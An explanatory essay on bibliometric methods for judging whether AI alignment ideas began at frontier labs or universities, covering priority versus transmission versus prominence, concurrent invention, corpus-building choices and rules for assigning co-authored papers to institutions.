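# Bibliometric methods for tracing the origins of AI alignment ideas across labs and universities

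## What it means to trace an idea through publications

Bibliometrics is the quantitative study of publications, including when they appeared, who wrote them, where the authors worked, and which earlier works they cite. Scholars of science have long used these records to follow ideas from one group to another. People now also use them to argue over whether a particular idea in AI alignment began at a company or a university.

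Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field's boundaries are unclear. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses the related term "AI safety" for technical research that aims to identify and avoid unintended behaviour in AI systems, and concedes that the term is a "fuzzy catch-all". CSET's survey covers three kinds of work. Robustness research deals with systems that seem to work well but fail in certain circumstances. Interpretability research tries to make sense of the millions or billions of numbers inside a trained model. Reward learning has a system learn its objective instead of following one written in advance, as is usual. CSET derived these categories from a 2018 post on a DeepMind research blog and a list of example topics for a fellowship at the funder Open Philanthropy. Neither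 source is a paper, which is fairly typical of how ideas spread in this field.

Much AI alignment research comes from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. University groups and non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research also do a good deal of it. Fellowship programmes such as MATS pair early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a few months, so a mentor from a lab and a student from a university may co-author a paper.

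The results come out in several forms. Preprints are papers that researchers post publicly, usually on the server arXiv, before or without peer review. Many appear months later in a reviewed version at a machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS. Labs also publish research on their own websites. A fair amount of alignment thinking first appears as posts on discussion sites such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. These posts present arguments or early results, with no formal review and often no reference list.

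A reference is an entry in a paper's list of earlier works. A database records it as a link from the newer paper to the older one, without the reason for the citation. Authors may cite a work to credit a method or idea they took from it, to show readers what else exists on the subject, to be courteous to a colleague or likely reviewer, or to criticize it. When Watson and Crick proposed the double helix of DNA in 1953, they cited a paper by Pauling and Corey whose three-stranded model they were rejecting. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) use this example in *Is Science Inevitable?*, a study of some 40 million journal articles, and warn that citation links alone cannot show that two papers build on the same idea.

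Citations also miss some of an idea's influence. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, counted more than 240 papers that cite the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of social action. Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, an early database of references, also searched for papers that use the term itself and found at least 60,000. Most of those authors had probably never read the essay, and the 240 citations can't show whether Merton influenced them.

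### Priority, transmission and prominence

"Where did the idea come from?" can mean three things: who stated or demonstrated it first (priority), whether one group took it from another (transmission), or whose version other people cite most (prominence). People arguing about labs and universities often switch between these questions, usually without noticing.

The first paper to publish an idea may not be the one most cited for it, as an invented case shows. Suppose the idea is that a second copy of a language model, given the first copy's answer but none of its reasoning, will catch errors that the first copy defends. Three people at a university post a preprint on the idea on 4 March. On 20 May a frontier lab publishes the same idea, with larger experiments and a well-made web page. The lab's team had started work the previous autumn and learned of the university group only when the preprint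 came out, and they then cited it as concurrent work. Two years later, 60 papers cite the university's version and 900 cite the lab's.

The university has priority by eleven weeks, and the lab has greater prominence by fifteen to one. There was no transmission, as neither took the idea from the other. People who say the idea came from academia and people who say it came from the labs can therefore both cite correct figures, but those figures don't show whether one side was building on the other's work.

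The dates, references and citation counts would all be the same if a member of the lab's team had heard a student from the university describe the idea at a workshop in October, before the team began, and had gone home and tried it. The idea would then have travelled from the university to the lab. The publication record would also be the same if the student had picked up the idea over lunch while interning at the lab the previous summer. In that case, the university group, which published first, would have borrowed the idea from the lab.

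Even priority, the easiest of the three to establish, depends on which rule is used. Until 2013, the United States gave a disputed patent, under certain conditions, to the first person to invent, even if someone else had filed first. Science mostly rewards the first to publish. In the hypothetical case, a first-to-invent rule might well favour the lab, whose team had been at work since autumn.

### Concurrent invention

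In the original version of the story, nobody borrowed. This is concurrent invention, in which two groups independently reach the same idea at about the same time. The stock example is Newton and Leibniz with calculus. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in 1922, and Merton built a theory on the phenomenon in a 1961 paper, calling the cases "multiples". He held that discoveries made only once are the ones that need special explanation, though most people treat multiples as curiosities. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog essay on his work, quotes his claim from the 1961 paper that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples".

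Two years later, Merton set out the reasoning again in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He argued that knowledge and tools accumulate until a discovery is within reach. Social needs, or developments inside the science, then turn the attention of enough people to the same problem, and the discovery becomes "virtually inevitable". For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton also argued that a discovery with only one discoverer is a multiple in the making, which others would have completed if the first scientist had not done so before them. His evidence was that scientists worry a great deal about priority, and they would have little cause to if nobody were close behind them. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

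That last step makes the theory rather hard to refute, because it counts even a single discoverer as confirmation, treating the case as a race that ended early. The lists also have problems. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, the management scholar Bikard recalls that critics harshly attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about what makes two ideas the same. Clancy's research review, *How common is independent discovery?*, observes that a list of examples proves only that concurrent invention can happen. To learn how often it happens, researchers also have to count the ideas that only one person had.

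Clancy collects several estimates of how often researchers independently reach the same result. In 1966 the sociologist Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians and natural scientists, and 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said this had happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance over a whole project is about 2.5%. Hill and Stein found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins in structural biology. Painter and colleagues looked at new technical words that caught on in evolutionary medicine and found that 5.6% had entered the field through more than one paper in the same year, though Clancy thinks this figure is too high. For American patents, the share is closer to 0.02%.

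Clancy's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Merton's. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will publish it within twenty years. The calculation assumes the same rate for every idea, but Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can see will be big. None of the studies measured machine learning separately. Alignment researchers read the same preprints within days of each other and often experiment on the same publicly available models, so their rate of independent discovery is probably not at the bottom of the range, but that is a guess.

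Independent invention can be rare and still be as likely as borrowing to explain why two papers overlap. Suppose that of 1,000 ideas, 25 were also invented independently by someone else and another 25 were copied without credit. Only 2.5% of the ideas were invented independently more than once, but if two papers share an idea and neither cites the other, the two explanations are equally likely. The odds depend on how common independent invention is relative to uncredited borrowing, which can't be measured from reference lists.

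Li and colleagues tried to find multiples at scale from citation data. They used the disruption index, D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ). For a given paper, Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and Nₖ is the number that cite only its references. They take a high score to mean that the paper has displaced its most-cited reference, and they count two high-scoring papers that displaced the same reference as multiples. They concluded from 12,564 influential papers with high scores that breakthroughs do come in multiples, as Merton said.

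One of their own examples shows the problem with this. They pair Watson and Crick's paper with one by Franklin and Gosling from the same year, and describe the second as an independent proposal of the double helix. But Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory before he and Crick built their model, so important evidence passed between the groups in a form that citation databases don't record.

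It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook a concurrent discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, a 2025 paper on the same index, explains how this happens when one of two concurrent papers cites the other, as the lab's paper did in the invented case. Later authors tend to cite both, so the index counts them as relying on the older work. The score can also change sharply if a single citation is missing from the database. If a paper has only one later citer, and that citer also cites one of the paper's references, the score is −1. Without the citation to that reference, the score is +1. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) goes further and rejects every version of the index that infers breakthroughs from citation patterns. Even if that is too sweeping, the index is unlikely to distinguish independent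 discoveries from borrowed ideas, because it uses only references.

### What evidence each question needs, and who is asking

Establishing priority requires dated public documents and a decision about what counts as stating the idea. A forum post with a one-line suggestion and a paper with a working experiment may be a year apart, and a reasonable person could count either as the first statement. Competition for priority also affects when scientists publish. Merton complained of scientists who kept their early work secret and then published prematurely to stake a claim.

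Showing that an idea passed from one group to another takes much more evidence, both that the second group had contact with the idea and of what it was already doing at the time. A citation helps, especially if the surrounding sentence acknowledges a debt. It is also useful to have drafts, code histories, workshop programmes, internship records, emails and interviews. Structural biologists have better evidence because they normally submit a finished protein model to a shared data bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see that two teams had been working on the same thing before either had published. Alignment research has no such data bank, and work that a lab never releases leaves no public trace.

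Personal testimony fills some of the gap, but it can be unreliable. Merton quotes a letter in which the surgeon William Halsted claims to have shown a colleague in Vienna, Wölfler, how to use cocaine as an anaesthetic. Wölfler had called the drug useless in surgery. He then praised it in a daily newspaper, and Halsted writes that it did not occur to Wölfler to mention him. If the letter is accurate, the idea passed from Halsted to Wölfler without a reference. But the only witness is Halsted, who wanted the credit, although a fellow surgeon, Harvey Cushing, described him as indifferent to priority.

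Prominence is the easiest to measure, because citation counts capture it more or less directly. Bikard's method identifies pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite side by side, and it has produced 10,927 candidate twins. These pairs show where a research community has decided to share credit, but not whether the credit is deserved. Merton noted that a published finding can go unnoticed until somebody makes it again, and the second discoverer may well receive the citations.

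People ask where an idea came from for different reasons. A hiring committee mostly cares about who had the idea first and who did the work, though it will usually be looking at a citation count. A funder deciding between university groups and fellowships needs to know whether the idea would have appeared anyway, so concurrent invention is the central issue. Merton warned funders against treating all duplication as waste, because if they pay only one team to work on a hard problem, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable". Policy makers considering public money for academic research, or disclosure rules for labs, need to know whether ideas actually move between universities and labs. Historians want to know about priority, concurrent invention and transmission, but unlike the others they can wait for letters to become available.

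## Choosing the papers and the databases

A study's corpus is the set of papers and posts that it analyses. If a work is missing from the corpus, the study can't identify it as the first source of an idea, trace its influence or count its citations. A poor corpus can therefore predetermine whether the study credits labs or universities with an idea.

To build a corpus, researchers decide what counts as alignment research, choose the databases and websites to search, filter the results, check the filter against human readers' judgments, and merge the versions of each work so that it counts only once. The definition of alignment research probably matters most. Researchers have based it on clusters of papers that cite each other, keywords, keywords plus a language model that reads the abstracts, or lists of organisations.

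### Citation clusters

CSET maintains a Map of Science, which groups research papers into clusters by their citation links and draws on several collections, including Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph and arXiv. Toner and Acharya (2022) used the map in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET's survey of robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They wrote a keyword list for the three areas and looked for clusters in which at least 5% of papers matched a keyword and at least half were AI papers. They found 42 such clusters and kept 13 after reading 20 to 30 titles from each. They then read random samples of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant, which left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers. All three areas had grown in the late 2010s, but the eight clusters together made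 up less than 1% of AI research.

The method finds papers that use unfamiliar words, as long as they cite the same literature as other papers on the topic, but it also picks up papers that don't belong. Toner and Acharya estimate that the share of relevant papers ranges from 96% in the cluster on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a system fail) to 62% in a small cluster on people training robots. If the estimates are right, about 12,700 of the 15,197 papers are on topic. But the estimates are rough. For a cluster of 1,352 papers on learning from human behaviour and feedback, the main text gives 81% and the appendix 56%, a difference of some 340 papers.

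The eight clusters leave out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and this omission would matter a great deal to anyone tracing ideas. The paper turned philosophical worries about AI into a list of technical problems, and much later work starts from it. On the map, it was in a cluster with books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and that cluster failed the test because fewer than half its papers counted as AI papers. Toner and Acharya noticed the omission and described the cluster in an appendix.

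Selecting papers by cluster can also hide uncredited borrowing between groups. Clusters are based on citations, so two groups that share an idea but cite neither each other nor the same earlier work tend to land in different clusters. A researcher who keeps only one of those clusters loses the evidence. The clusters also change over time. CSET updated the map in August 2021, before the survey came out, and the eight clusters no longer exist in their original form. Toner and Acharya could only point readers to the nearest replacements. Anyone using such a map should therefore save the list of papers as well as the cluster numbers.

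### Keywords

Keyword search is an older and simpler method. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics, including value alignment, reward hacking and AI ethics. They adjusted the queries on Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were on topic, but gave up on finding a clean enough query for some topics, such as verifiability. They found a marked rise in research after 2015, most of it in interpretability.

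That 90% is the corpus's precision, the share of selected papers that belong. Recall is the share of all the papers that belong that the search found. A search can have high precision and still miss most of a field. Low recall does more damage to questions of origin, because readers can spot irrelevant papers in the results but not missing ones.

Precision also depends on the definition of safety research. In Juric and colleagues' results, the journals with the most technical safety papers were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*. Decision trees appeared as a keyword 1,017 times and fuzzy systems 929 times. Few people in alignment today would recognise this as their field. Including these papers may still be defensible, since people can read a decision tree and interpretability was one of the search topics. But if a corpus reaches back to 1985, decades before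 today's frontier labs existed, and counts readable decision trees as safety research, universities will naturally appear to have worked on safety first.

### Keywords plus a language model

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords only for a first pass. They began with all 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 11,831 matched at least one of their 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each match by its title and abstract, and kept the 6,442 papers it classified as mainly about safety or ethics.

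The second pass removed a much larger share of papers from some conferences than from others. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the model kept 602 of the 613 papers that matched a keyword. From the language-processing conferences, it kept 2,156 of 6,174. A keyword list that works well at one conference may return mostly irrelevant papers at another, so a single overall error rate isn't very useful.

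Roytburg and Miller tested both passes, which is more than most such studies do. They tested the keywords on 225 papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on unrelated topics. The keywords caught 90.7% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. These figures are probably too high, because the test papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. The false-positive rates were 41.3% for safety keywords and 56% for ethics keywords. These rates can't apply to ordinary conference papers, because only 13% of NeurIPS papers matched any keyword. They may include safety keywords that matched ethics papers and ethics keywords that matched safety papers.

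For the language model, two people judged 120 of its decisions themselves. Studies usually report this kind of agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by guessing:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Roytburg and Miller give a kappa of 0.925 and say that the two human judges agreed on 111 of the 120 papers. But 111/120 is 0.925, so the figure appears to be plain agreement, pₒ. If each judge accepted about half the papers, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.85, which is still high. The model agreed with one judge on 109 papers and with the other on 113, so it did about as well as a second person would. But all 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the test can't show what the keywords missed.

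The corpus was for a study of co-authorship, which found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv because preprints are not peer reviewed, because many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and because they saw no workable way to search all of arXiv. Those reasons are sensible for a study of who works with whom. In a study of origins, however, excluding arXiv replaces a paper's first-preprint date, when its first version went online, with the date of a conference. It also loses papers that never appeared at a conference, such as Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, an influential 2022 preprint on having a model judge answers against a written set of principles.

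### Lists of organisations

Researchers can start from the people known to work on a subject instead of from its vocabulary. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) studied research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the three. They found 80 papers and sorted them into eleven categories, with 31 on improving human feedback and 19 on interpretability.

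Two categories were empty: safety among several interacting AI systems, and control of AI systems that their developers don't trust. Delaney and colleagues describe these as young approaches that academics and civil society were exploring. The corpus is useful for finding gaps in what companies do, but because it leaves out universities, it can't show where the work in the other nine categories began. The arXiv search's first-author rule also excludes some papers with lab involvement, such as those with a student as first author and an OpenAI mentor as last author.

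Missing even a few papers can distort the results from a small corpus. Delaney and colleagues corrected their report in September 2024 because an error in their code had dropped relevant arXiv papers from an earlier version. Their corpus has 80 papers in total, so each one makes up more than 1% of it.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared a corpus of AI safety papers with one of AI ethics papers. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Because no peer-reviewed conference is devoted solely to safety, they started with an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added papers from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. They concluded that 95.4% of the papers in the combined corpus did not engage in any depth with the other field.

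The reported kappas of 0.68 and 0.62 measure agreement on how far each paper engages with the other field and brings the two together, not whether the corpus is sound. They were 0.48 and 0.38 before the researchers read the language model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings.

A list of organisations finds preprints that a conference corpus misses, but it has its own bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their 35 names from earlier surveys of the field, so people who were already well known were more likely to be included. Someone who had an idea early but never became prominent may be missing, and the idea will then seem to have started with someone more famous. Lists also bring in papers that have little to do with safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety corpus includes *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, which sounds like ordinary machine learning. They applied inclusion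 criteria, but these apparently don't always exclude a famous safety researcher's other work.

### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods and is the study that bears most directly on labs and universities. It compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used keywords and an OpenAI language model to select 1,178 on "safety and reliability". Their definition of that term includes bias, privacy, security and policy, and alignment is only one of its eight categories. They do not report how often the model agreed with human readers.

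| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| Other generative AI papers | 6,104 | 2,157 |
| All papers, adjusted for authorship | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations, adjusted for authorship | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Average citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

The adjusted rows use fractional counting, which divides a paper's credit among institutions by their share of its authors. The second row's label differs from the original because the row almost certainly holds only the papers that are not about safety. Strauss and colleagues call it "all generative AI", but its two numbers add up to 8,261, which is 1,178 short of their stated total, and 1,178 is exactly the number of safety papers. The adjusted figures have the same gap.

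The companies had fewer than half as many papers as the universities but about one and a half times as many citations. Google DeepMind alone had 69,453 citations. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. These counts are good evidence of prominence, at least among these eleven institutions, but hardly evidence of who had an idea first. Strauss and colleagues point out that citation totals take no account of originality.

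Two footnotes by Strauss and colleagues show how easily such totals go wrong. They took most of their data from OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, but found no Anthropic papers there, even though OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers and Anthropic posts much of its research on arXiv. The papers may have been in OpenAlex but not linked to the company. Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's work from its website instead. If they had relied on OpenAlex alone, they would have counted no papers from one of the most active alignment labs, rather than 62 papers and 8,127 citations.

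The other footnote concerns InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 paper on training a language model with people's ratings of its answers. The paper, which had only OpenAI authors, seems to have been missing from the data. It had about 13,000 citations, roughly as many as all 433 papers credited to the University of Washington combined. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total by 73%, from 17,709 to about 30,700, and move OpenAI from behind Stanford, which has 19,701, to more than 50% ahead.

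Both errors understate the companies' contribution, so fixing them strengthens the overall finding. But the fixes also introduced inconsistencies. Strauss and colleagues scraped the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI but not Meta's, and they say they probably undercounted corporate research as a result. A web article could count if it came from Anthropic but not if it came from a Berkeley group. The study also counted every research article on the two scraped sites as generative AI, while works from OpenAlex had to contain a term such as "language model" or "transformer".

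The choice of institutions also affects where ideas seem to start. All six universities are American, and the sample includes no non-profits. If Redwood Research or a group at Oxford publishes an idea without a co-author from one of the eleven institutions, and researchers at Stanford take it up a year later, the idea will seem to start at Stanford.

OpenAlex may have filled these gaps since early 2025. Anyone building a corpus should check by searching for Anthropic and InstructGPT in OpenAlex, Scopus and Semantic Scholar, which takes a minute or two in each.

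### Several versions of one work

The same research may exist as a web article, two or three versions of a preprint and a conference paper. Counting each version separately inflates the totals of researchers who republish often. Keeping only one version gives a better count, but if it isn't the earliest, the date the research first appeared is lost.

Strauss and colleagues removed duplicate titles and generally kept the peer-reviewed version. That is reasonable for counting papers and citations, but it is the worst choice for establishing who published an idea first, because the peer-reviewed version usually comes out last.

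Titles are an unreliable way to match versions of a work. OpenAI announced InstructGPT in an article titled "Aligning language models to follow instructions", but the paper is titled *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A program that compares titles will usually treat these as two works. The Strauss corpus contained the article but listed no citations for it. Its citation counts came from title searches on Google Scholar, so the change of title may well explain the missing citations.

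It is safer to keep one record for each work and list every version under it, with its title and date. The earliest date then determines priority. A reference to any version counts as a reference to the work, and a later paper that cites both the preprint and the conference version counts only once. Comparing author lists and abstracts as well as titles will find most of the renamed versions. Somebody still has to look at the doubtful pairs, because a conference paper may contain an important idea that its first preprint lacked.

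### Posts, system cards and web articles

Most databases hold little besides papers. Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that much interesting safety research appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, making people more likely to reinvent it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that their corpus may miss what happens on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Roytburg and Miller exclude such posts from their corpus, but cite one when they introduce the distinction between outer alignment (roughly, whether developers have set the right objective) and inner alignment (roughly, whether the model has really learned it).

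System cards are reports that labs release with new models to describe their testing. Strauss and colleagues did not count them, although they cite OpenAI's o1 card when discussing persuasion risks. A lab may mention an odd behaviour in a system card and never write a paper about it. If a university group reads the card, studies the behaviour and publishes a paper, a corpus of papers will show the university as the source.

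An invented example shows how the omission can favour either side. On 12 January, a doctoral student describes an idea in a forum post. On 3 March, a lab publishes a web article showing that it works. A university group posts a preprint on 20 April, and the lab posts its own on 9 June. The lab's paper appears at a conference in December. The university group's paper is rejected once and appears the following summer.

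| What the corpus contains | Earliest work in it | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | Lab's paper, December | Lab |
| Conference papers and preprints | University preprint, 20 April | University |
| The same, plus company web articles | Lab's article, 3 March | Lab |
| The same, plus forum posts | Student's post, 12 January | University |

Each addition reverses the answer, although the dates stay the same. The last row does not prove that the lab read the student's post.

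Including every post isn't practical because there are so many and most contain no research. One compromise is to add any post, system card or web article that a paper in the corpus cites. This finds the influential ones with little effort but misses those that nobody credited, which are the ones at issue in a dispute over borrowing. If the question is about a single idea, it is better to search the forums and company sites for it directly.

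### Tests for a bad corpus

A quick way to test a corpus's coverage is to list ten landmark works before building it, then check whether it contains them. The list should include work from labs, universities and non-profits, with a couple of items that aren't papers, and should be drawn from sources other than the surveys that supplied the keywords. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a good candidate. Toner and Acharya's eight clusters don't contain it, and the corpora of Roytburg and Miller, Delaney and colleagues, and Strauss and colleagues all begin too late to include it. None of those studies set out to find where ideas began, so the omission isn't a fault in them. But in a corpus that begins in 2020, the first paper that year on an older idea can look like its origin.

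Finding all ten landmark papers is only limited evidence that the corpus is complete. A corpus that held 74% of the relevant works would still contain all ten about one time in twenty, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. Landmark papers are also easier to find than obscure ones, which may contain the first statement of an idea.

A direct way to check recall is to read a random sample of the papers the keywords excluded. Roytburg and Miller's keywords excluded about 90,500. If someone read 300 of these and found three that belonged, that would suggest about 900 missing papers, against 6,442 in the corpus. With only three hits, the true number could be anywhere from about 200 to 2,600, but this check would still be more informative than another test on papers the keywords had already accepted.

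Other faults show up in simple tables. A count of papers by institution and year would have immediately revealed the gap in Anthropic's papers, and a sudden drop at any active lab may also mean that papers are missing. From a list of the most common journals and keywords, people who work in the field can usually tell within a few minutes whether the corpus covers the right subject. Running the same search in a second database shows which works appear in only one of the two, and somebody can then check those by hand.

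Finally, researchers should check whether the ranking changes when they add or remove a few of the most-cited works. Citations are so concentrated that one record can change the order of two institutions, as it did for OpenAI and Stanford.

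## Assigning each paper to a lab, a university or both

Assigning a paper to an institution is easy when all its authors work in one place, but when they come from both a lab and a university, researchers need a rule for dividing the credit. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, found 32 such rules. She had earlier examined a sample of 99 bibliometric studies, and in two thirds of them the choice of rule could affect the results.

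### One paper under seven rules

A hypothetical paper has ten authors. The first, a fellow on a programme such as MATS, ran most of the experiments. The next six work at universities, four at one and two at another. The last three work at a frontier lab, and the tenth author is the fellow's mentor, who suggested the project.

The simplest rule is any affiliation, also called full counting, which credits the whole paper to every institution with at least one author. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) describes several versions of fractional counting, which divides the credit. If a paper has ten authors from four organisations, counting by author gives each author a tenth of the credit, and counting by organisation gives each organisation a quarter. In harmonic counting, an author's share depends on their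 position, so the second author gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. Other rules give all the credit to the first author's institution or to the last author's. A person or a language model can also judge which organisation led the work.

| Rule | Universities | Lab | Fellowship programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
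| Fractional, by organisation | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harmonic (rounded) | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| First author | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last author | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading organisation | 0 | 0 | 1, if the programme counts as host |

Anyone who wants to credit the universities, the lab or the programme can find a respectable rule for it, so it helps to decide on the question before choosing the rule.

Fractional counting by author is usually best for measuring prominence. If a paper with authors at four organisations has 500 citations, the any-affiliation rule credits all 500 to each organisation, for a total of 2,000. Waltman and van Eck object that this favours fields where co-authorship is common and co-authored papers attract more citations. They also prefer counting by author to counting by organisation. If nine authors work at one organisation and one works at another, an even split between the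 organisations probably gives the first too little credit. Giving each author an equal share is also a guess, but a better one.

The any-affiliation rule makes more sense for tracing how ideas move between labs and universities. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes the argument that full counting measures participation and fractional counting measures contribution. A lab researcher who writes a paper with nine academics may deserve only a tenth of the credit, but can still carry an idea between the lab and the university.

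No assignment rule is much use on its own for establishing who had an idea first. Someone has to find the earliest paper and then work out whose idea it was. The first author probably did the work, and the last author may have had the idea. If the two come from different institutions, as they do here, it is safer to classify the paper as joint unless a contributions statement shows whose idea it was.

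The any-affiliation rule has a further problem, which is that large teams are more likely to include somebody from a company. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, correct for this. If a is the share of all authors who are academics and c is the share who work at companies, the chance that a random team of k people includes both is

P(k) = 1 − [(1 − a)ᵏ + (1 − c)ᵏ − (1 − a − c)ᵏ]

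If 85% of researchers are academics and 15% work for companies, a random pair is mixed (includes both) about 26% of the time and a random team of ten about 80% of the time. For papers in arXiv's AI category from 2021 to 2025, Maganur and Kejriwal divided the actual share of mixed papers by the share expected if teams formed at random. The ratio was well below one in every major subfield, so company and university researchers write together less often than they would by chance. To estimate the proportions of academics and company researchers, they assumed that academics make up half of every mixed paper's authors, which is only roughly true.

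### What author order can show

First-author and last-author rules depend on what the order of names means. In computer science, the first author is usually the main contributor and the last is the senior person who supervised the work, but theorists often list names alphabetically. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that 15.4% of multi-author computer science publications appeared in venues where alphabetical order is the custom. The AI conference AAAI was not one of these venues.

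*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) treats the last author as the project leader. To test this assumption, the researchers measured how many papers list their authors alphabetically. The share ranged from about 15% in materials science to 22% in geology, but they estimated that only 1.58% of papers did so on purpose. Two names fall in alphabetical order by chance half the time, but ten do so only about once in 3.6 million, so if a ten-author paper is alphabetical, its first and last authors should get no special credit.

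In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) applied the first-author rule to 20,549 papers from the AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 1,919 had authors from both companies and academia. The share of these joint papers with an academic first author was half in 2010 and has stayed at around 80% since 2012. They concluded that academia leads most of the collaborations, which I'd accept as a finding about who writes the papers.

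The affiliations printed on a paper are imperfect evidence of whose ideas it contains, because a doctoral student who does a project as a company intern may list only the university.

For some questions, the choice of rule hardly matters. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) examined 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a language-processing conference, and counted a paper as industry work if at least one author came from a company. By that rule, 44% were industry papers. Classifying papers by where most of their authors worked changed the main results only slightly. A ranking of individual organisations is more sensitive to the rule than a study like this one, which measured how much a whole field relies on companies.

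### Finding the affiliations

Every rule depends on where the authors work, which often isn't recorded in a usable form. Maganur and Kejriwal took affiliations from OpenAlex and from the web versions of papers, then used a language model to label them. For 2025, they still couldn't place 16,462 of 44,832 papers, or 37%. They read 50 of these and found that 62% were academic and 30% mixed. Applying those shares to all the unplaced papers raises the number of mixed papers from 7,441 to about 12,400, or from 17% of the year's papers to 28%. With a sample of only 50, the true number could be anywhere from about 10,600 to 14,700.

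Non-profits don't fit a two-way split between industry and academia. Yamauchi and Katsurai counted only companies as industry and everything else as academia, so they would have coded a non-profit such as Redwood Research as academic. When the affiliation text was no help, Maganur and Kejriwal used email addresses and treated those ending in ".ai" as industry. That rule would code FAR.AI, an alignment non-profit, as a company. Non-profits do so much alignment research that they need a third category, which takes little extra work to add.

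### The 2026 conference tracker

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 tracker of the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, clearly shows the effect of the rule in alignment research. The tracker used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 through ICML 2026 by their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety, and put fairness and general reliability in separate classes.

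To find the organisations behind the safety papers, the makers searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention, and chose the organisation that seemed to have led the work.

MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Google DeepMind had the most papers with at least one affiliated author, with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Google DeepMind led about two in five of the papers its researchers worked on. The makers attribute the difference to lab researchers co-authoring and mentoring work that other people lead.

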